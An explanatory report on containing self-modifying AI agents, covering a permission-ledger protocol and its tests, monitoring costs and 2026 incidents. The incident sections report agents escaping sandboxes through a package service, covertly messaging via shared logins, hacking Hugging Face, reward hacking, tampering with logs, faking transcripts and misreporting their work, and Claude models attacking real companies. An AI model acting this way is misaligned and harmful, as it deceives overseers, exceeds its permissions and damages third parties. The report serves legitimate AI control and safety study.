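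In Zhu and Wang's protocol, restoring old code creates a new agent. An agent's identity depends on its code, its parent, the grant it descends from and a serial number that the ledger never reuses, so two agents with identical code still have different identities. Suppose version 1 spends 60 of its 100 units. Version 2 replaces it, spends 15 and turns out to be faulty, so the user restores version 1's code as version 3. Version 3's parent is version 2, and it can receive at most the remaining 25 units. It cannot use version 1's approvals. If the user has revoked version 1 or version 2, version 3 cannot act without a new, independent grant.

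Zhu and Wang's rules make recovery slower. OurArk could still restore an agent's previous code automatically, but the restored agent could not take any protected action until someone certified it again.

Zhu and Wang prove that a system following these rules keeps descendants within the original grant, stops every revoked line, never has an old version and its replacement active together, and never gives a restored agent its old authority back. The proofs depend on ten assumptions, including that every protected effect passes through the ledger's checks and that the ledger has a complete record of every agent's ancestry. The ledger must also never go back to an earlier state. If an administrator restored it from last week's backup, all the money spent since then would appear to be available again.

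### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and ran it on 32 cases, having set the correct decision for each in advance. Twenty-four of the cases change one of six parts of an agent: its code, its choice of model, its installed skills, its memory rules, the program that interprets its policies, or its enforcement settings. Each part is changed in four ways. The ledger should accept a harmless rewrite or a reduction in authority, and reject a change that would give the agent more authority or weaken a control. The other eight cases include ordinary replacement, copied budgets, revocation, rollback and an agent that certifies itself. Across all 32 cases, the ledger should accept 14 and reject 18.

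The researchers ran every case once through direct commands and once through a message queue, and all 64 decisions were as expected. Both routes lead to the same ledger, so their agreement shows only that both pass on requests correctly. A separate checking program accepted the records of all 64 runs and rejected all 28 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

The researchers also compared the ledger with four simpler rules on the same cases.

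| Rule | Correct decisions, of 32 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the permission for as long as the session lasts | 14 | Accepts all 18 cases it should reject |
| Cancel the permission after any change | 18 | Rejects all 14 cases it should accept |
| Revoke permissions along the chain of delegation | 23 | Misses weakened controls, copied budgets, overlapping versions and rollback |
| Check each new version against its parent's limits | 29 | Misses copied budgets and two problems with inherited authority |
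| Zhu and Wang's ledger | 32 | None |

Checking each version separately does well here because three quarters of the cases concern a change to a single agent. Zhu and Wang chose that mix, so the table doesn't show how often the remaining problems would come up in practice. They also wrote the four simpler rules themselves to represent different kinds of system, and did not run anyone else's software.

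A crash-recovery test stopped the prototype at 16 points during a replacement. After restarting, the prototype was in the complete state from before the change in 12 cases and the complete state from after it in 4. It never had both versions active or neither. Another test ran commands from two rival successors in 32 different orders. One successor won each time, and the ledger refused further spending by the old version. The commands ran one after another on one machine, so the results don't show what happens when requests arrive at the same moment or when the ledger is spread over several computers.

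Two further tests used public software. For OurArk, the researchers created a real descendant of the agent Enoch and restarted it in a fresh process, where none of its inherited tests failed, though 5 did not run. The ledger then activated the descendant, allowed it to act and refused the same action by its predecessor. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers used the system's own editing tool to make one change they had written themselves. The ledger again accepted the new version and refused the old one. The researchers did not run the evolutionary search, which needs outside language models and downloaded benchmarks. They also repeated the 32 cases with each system, but these 64 decisions concern only one descendant and one edit. In both tests, the ledger ran as a separate program, and neither system's code uses it.

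A larger gap is that every case came with a correct description of what the change did. In use, someone would have to find out whether an edit was a harmless rewrite or had weakened a control, which the prototype does not attempt. It also doesn't verify the identity of the people and programs sending it commands, although the proofs assume that something does.

Zhu and Wang both list the company Accentrust as an affiliation, alongside a university. The source files released with their paper do not include the prototype or its records, so readers cannot rerun the tests from those files. The tests included no actual program search, so they did not measure how much useful work a population of agents would lose by sharing one budget.

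## What does a fixed boundary cost, and where does it fail?

A budget that all of an agent's descendants must share may prevent some useful work. A more general objection is that any part of a system that cannot change will limit how far the rest can improve.

### Control and creativity

An open-ended search keeps producing new kinds of things instead of working towards one stated goal. The usual example is biological evolution, which favoured only survival and reproduction but eventually produced human intelligence. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman ask whether people could control such a search without making it less creative.

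They describe two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their results. In the other, a central agency tells them what to study and restricts what they share. The second society would probably make much slower progress, but the first might publish the design of a new weapon.

Past attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads introduced to Australia did great ecological damage without fixing the problem they were meant to solve.

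Incentives can also stop working when conditions change. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but where food is plentiful it contributes to obesity. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that constraints on an open-ended system can become ineffective as the system develops, so people would have to keep updating them. If so, a boundary that nobody can change may eventually fail.

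However, an improver can be free to change itself without being free to change its permissions. Hyperagents, for instance, rewrote its own improver but could not change its evaluator. In the example of the two societies, the scientists could study and share whatever they liked but would need permission to take anything out of the laboratory. The boundary is fixed only for the improver, so the people who granted the permissions can still revise them.

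This reply is weaker when a search has to act on the world to learn. L3M's restricted agents solved only about two thirds as many tasks as its agents with a command line. Testing a candidate can also do harm, for example if a robot's new control program damages the robot. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark in which a search has to find good solutions without ever trying dangerous ones. They also suggest that people could guide the search, but warn that this could be "intractably expensive". They propose experiments but report none, so it remains unclear how much improvement a fixed boundary would prevent.

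### The price of checking

Checks also cost money, delay work and take up people's time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's own models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.

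If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate, although how much work this creates for staff depends heavily on it.

Even a small false-alarm rate can hold up a lot of legitimate work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor flags all ten, along with 0.1% of the harmless actions. Staff receive about 1,010 alerts a day, about 1% of them real. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of the harmless actions, there would be about 110 alerts, which two or three people could handle.

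Delays have been substantial too. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for outputs that score well) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many workloads for Astra, its next major model. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

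During these delays, OpenAI was largely repairing and strengthening controls that agents had already got past, so the delays don't measure how much time a working boundary takes. Stronger controls would have taken time to build anyway, but building them earlier might have avoided the interruptions.

A permission check is much simpler than monitoring a model's reasoning, because ordinary code can compare a request with a list of granted permissions. Testing new versions can cost more than optimisation saves when each version is used only briefly. A company can reduce its staff's workload by letting fixed code decide routine requests and involving people only when an action would be hard to undo, but agents can misuse routine permissions too.

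### Permitted actions with an unapproved result

In May 2026 OpenAI was training agents that could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. All the agents shared the same login. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

In its technical report on the incident that followed, OpenAI says the agents built this board with the login details they had received, without exploiting any vulnerability. The login allowed them to leave each note, but together the notes let agents that were supposed to work separately cooperate, which OpenAI had not approved.

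Narrower permissions would have helped, but they block only the routes that someone has thought of. If each agent had been able to read packages but not write anything, it could not have left notes this way. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads in early July, and within days agents had found another way to leave messages in the same service.

Another remedy is to monitor an agent's whole run instead of checking one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused its employees' access, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. Such monitoring might detect that a series of permitted actions is leading to an unintended result. But it relies on interpreting what the agent is doing, so it can't provide the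 kind of guarantee that checking each action against a fixed limit can.

### From a sandbox to Hugging Face

Zhang and Zhang's guarantee that no effect exceeds the ceiling depends on complete mediation, and several events of 2026 show how hard this is to achieve. The systems involved were language-model agents whose operators believed the agents were inside a boundary. They were not doing program search, because none of them generated versions of an agent's code and selected among them.

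In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had authorised the agents to attack test programs inside sandboxes and to install packages through Artifactory. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They then found login details accidentally exposed by users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

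Artifactory was an opening in OpenAI's boundary because it had its own internet connection, which it needed for downloading packages. Anderson's reference monitor was supposed to be small enough for people to verify, and a general-purpose package service is not nearly that small. Once the agents were on the internet, OpenAI's controls could no longer limit what they did with the exposed login details, and Hugging Face's systems gave access to anyone who presented those details.

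OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a main cause. Most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating. But some had read online that the scoring program would also check how they got their answers, and they told the others. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face, hoping to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the scoring program lacked the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

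The agents also mistook messages for permission. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, though the second had no right to give it. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

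### The warnings and the record

Some OpenAI staff had noticed parts of this much earlier. In late May, a team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated linked it to the agents but advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline after finding that someone had gained administrator access to it. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

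OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It traced the attack only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Investigators then reconstructed events from the agents' recorded reasoning and actions. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked the main findings.

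METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

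Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board, and that they tried to trick the scoring program in ways that included trying to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a second-hand summary, reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were "spoofed", or faked. If that figure is right, an agent's transcript alone is poor evidence of what it did.

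### Anthropic's open connection

The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model and organisation.

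Anthropic had authorised the models to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access but did not limit where they could look. The internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

In four runs, a fictional company in the test had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows. It eventually recognised that the system was real, but continued in all four runs.

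In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. One belonged to a security company, and Claude took login details from that system and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

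In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says this pattern might mean that newer models behave better, but three uncontrolled incidents are too few to tell.

Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July by reading its own transcripts. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. When it published its account, it was discussing an outside review with METR.

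In these tests, the boundary existed only as a sentence in the instructions. The models reasoned from a false statement about their environment, and nothing outside the models blocked connections to other machines. A network-enforced list of permitted machines would have stopped all three attacks regardless of the models' reasoning. Anthropic also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the attacks.

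### Catching an escape sooner

After July, OpenAI restricted its training environments and monitored them more widely. On 20 September a model in training still reached the internet, this time through a network configuration error, and queried a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

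So complete mediation had failed again, but people found out in minutes instead of days. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works for every research workload, so each team doesn't have to build its own.

OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the original attack reached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying the July incident, so they were likely to do well on it. A replay also can't show how the agents would have responded to an intervention. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says companies should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

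### GPT-6.1 Astra

The same month as the second escape, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, based its account partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The Journal reported that in internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It also tended to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

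People found the problem before release, so this case is little evidence of whether a boundary would have contained the model. It does show that a successor can be worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions. If users had transferred GPT-6 Astra's permissions to the new model, they would have relied on Astra's record, which didn't describe the new model. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model, so it will have to check whether these tendencies return.

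### How far the incidents apply to program search

The July agents' training favoured behaviour that scored well, although the agents did not revise their own code. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code. OpenAI says training reinforced this behaviour and may have made the model more likely to act similarly during the July tests. A program search that selects for high scores could favour such behaviour too.

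In a later test, OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Program search often edits the harness and instructions, so it could remove whatever had been restraining the model.

The incidents don't show how often a self-modifying agent would escape, or that a small, well-tested permission check would fail. Unlike most agents, those in cybersecurity tests have instructions to break into systems.

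### Safety cases for training runs

AI companies also run a slower loop, in which today's models help develop later ones. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI says fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today, but warns that development may become harder for people to supervise as AI does more of the research.

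Checking every change by hand soon becomes impractical. If a company's AI systems proposed 2,000 code changes a day and a person needed 15 minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, or the full working time of more than 60 people. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder, because it changes a model's weights many times in one run and nobody can read those changes as they would read code.

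In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that people approve whole training runs instead. Before a major reinforcement learning run, the team would prepare a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries, but OpenAI would apply it earlier, to training.

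According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, such as a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Those in charge of the run would also be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The research leader may want the run to go ahead, so the arrangement depends on at least one other reviewer being willing to veto it.

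The managers would approve the plan for the run, including its containment and monitoring, but not each change during the run. If nobody responded to a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would also preserve anything false that an agent had written, such as the test report invented in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

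Another recommendation covers inheritance between models, which occurs when developers use one model to write training data for another or to grade its answers. If they later find that the first model was misaligned, they should be able to identify everything it contributed to and remove the effects. This resembles Zhu and Wang's list of revoked ancestors, but cleanup is much harder because it may require retraining a model, while a ledger can reject a payment immediately.

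The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In November, it said it had introduced safety cases, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It also said that an internal safety group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For Astra, OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before more employees could use the model.

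### Checks from outside the company

Outsiders have begun to examine some of this evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, partly to assess whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers and whether monitors would detect it.

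OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

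Those who review these systems also rely more and more on AI. In August OpenAI said it expected models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its strongest models already test its sandboxes by trying to escape. This may be the only way to find flaws quickly enough. But if the same models also wrote the code for the sandboxes and monitors, the improver would help build its own boundary. People, or systems that do not share the models' faults, would then have to check that code before it took effect.

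Under OpenAI's latest proposal, companies could continue only if they demonstrated adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of measured capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December. At the first level, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the model. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce these requirements.

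OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It has published results for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore reach a capability level that requires new safeguards without this showing in its perplexity figures.
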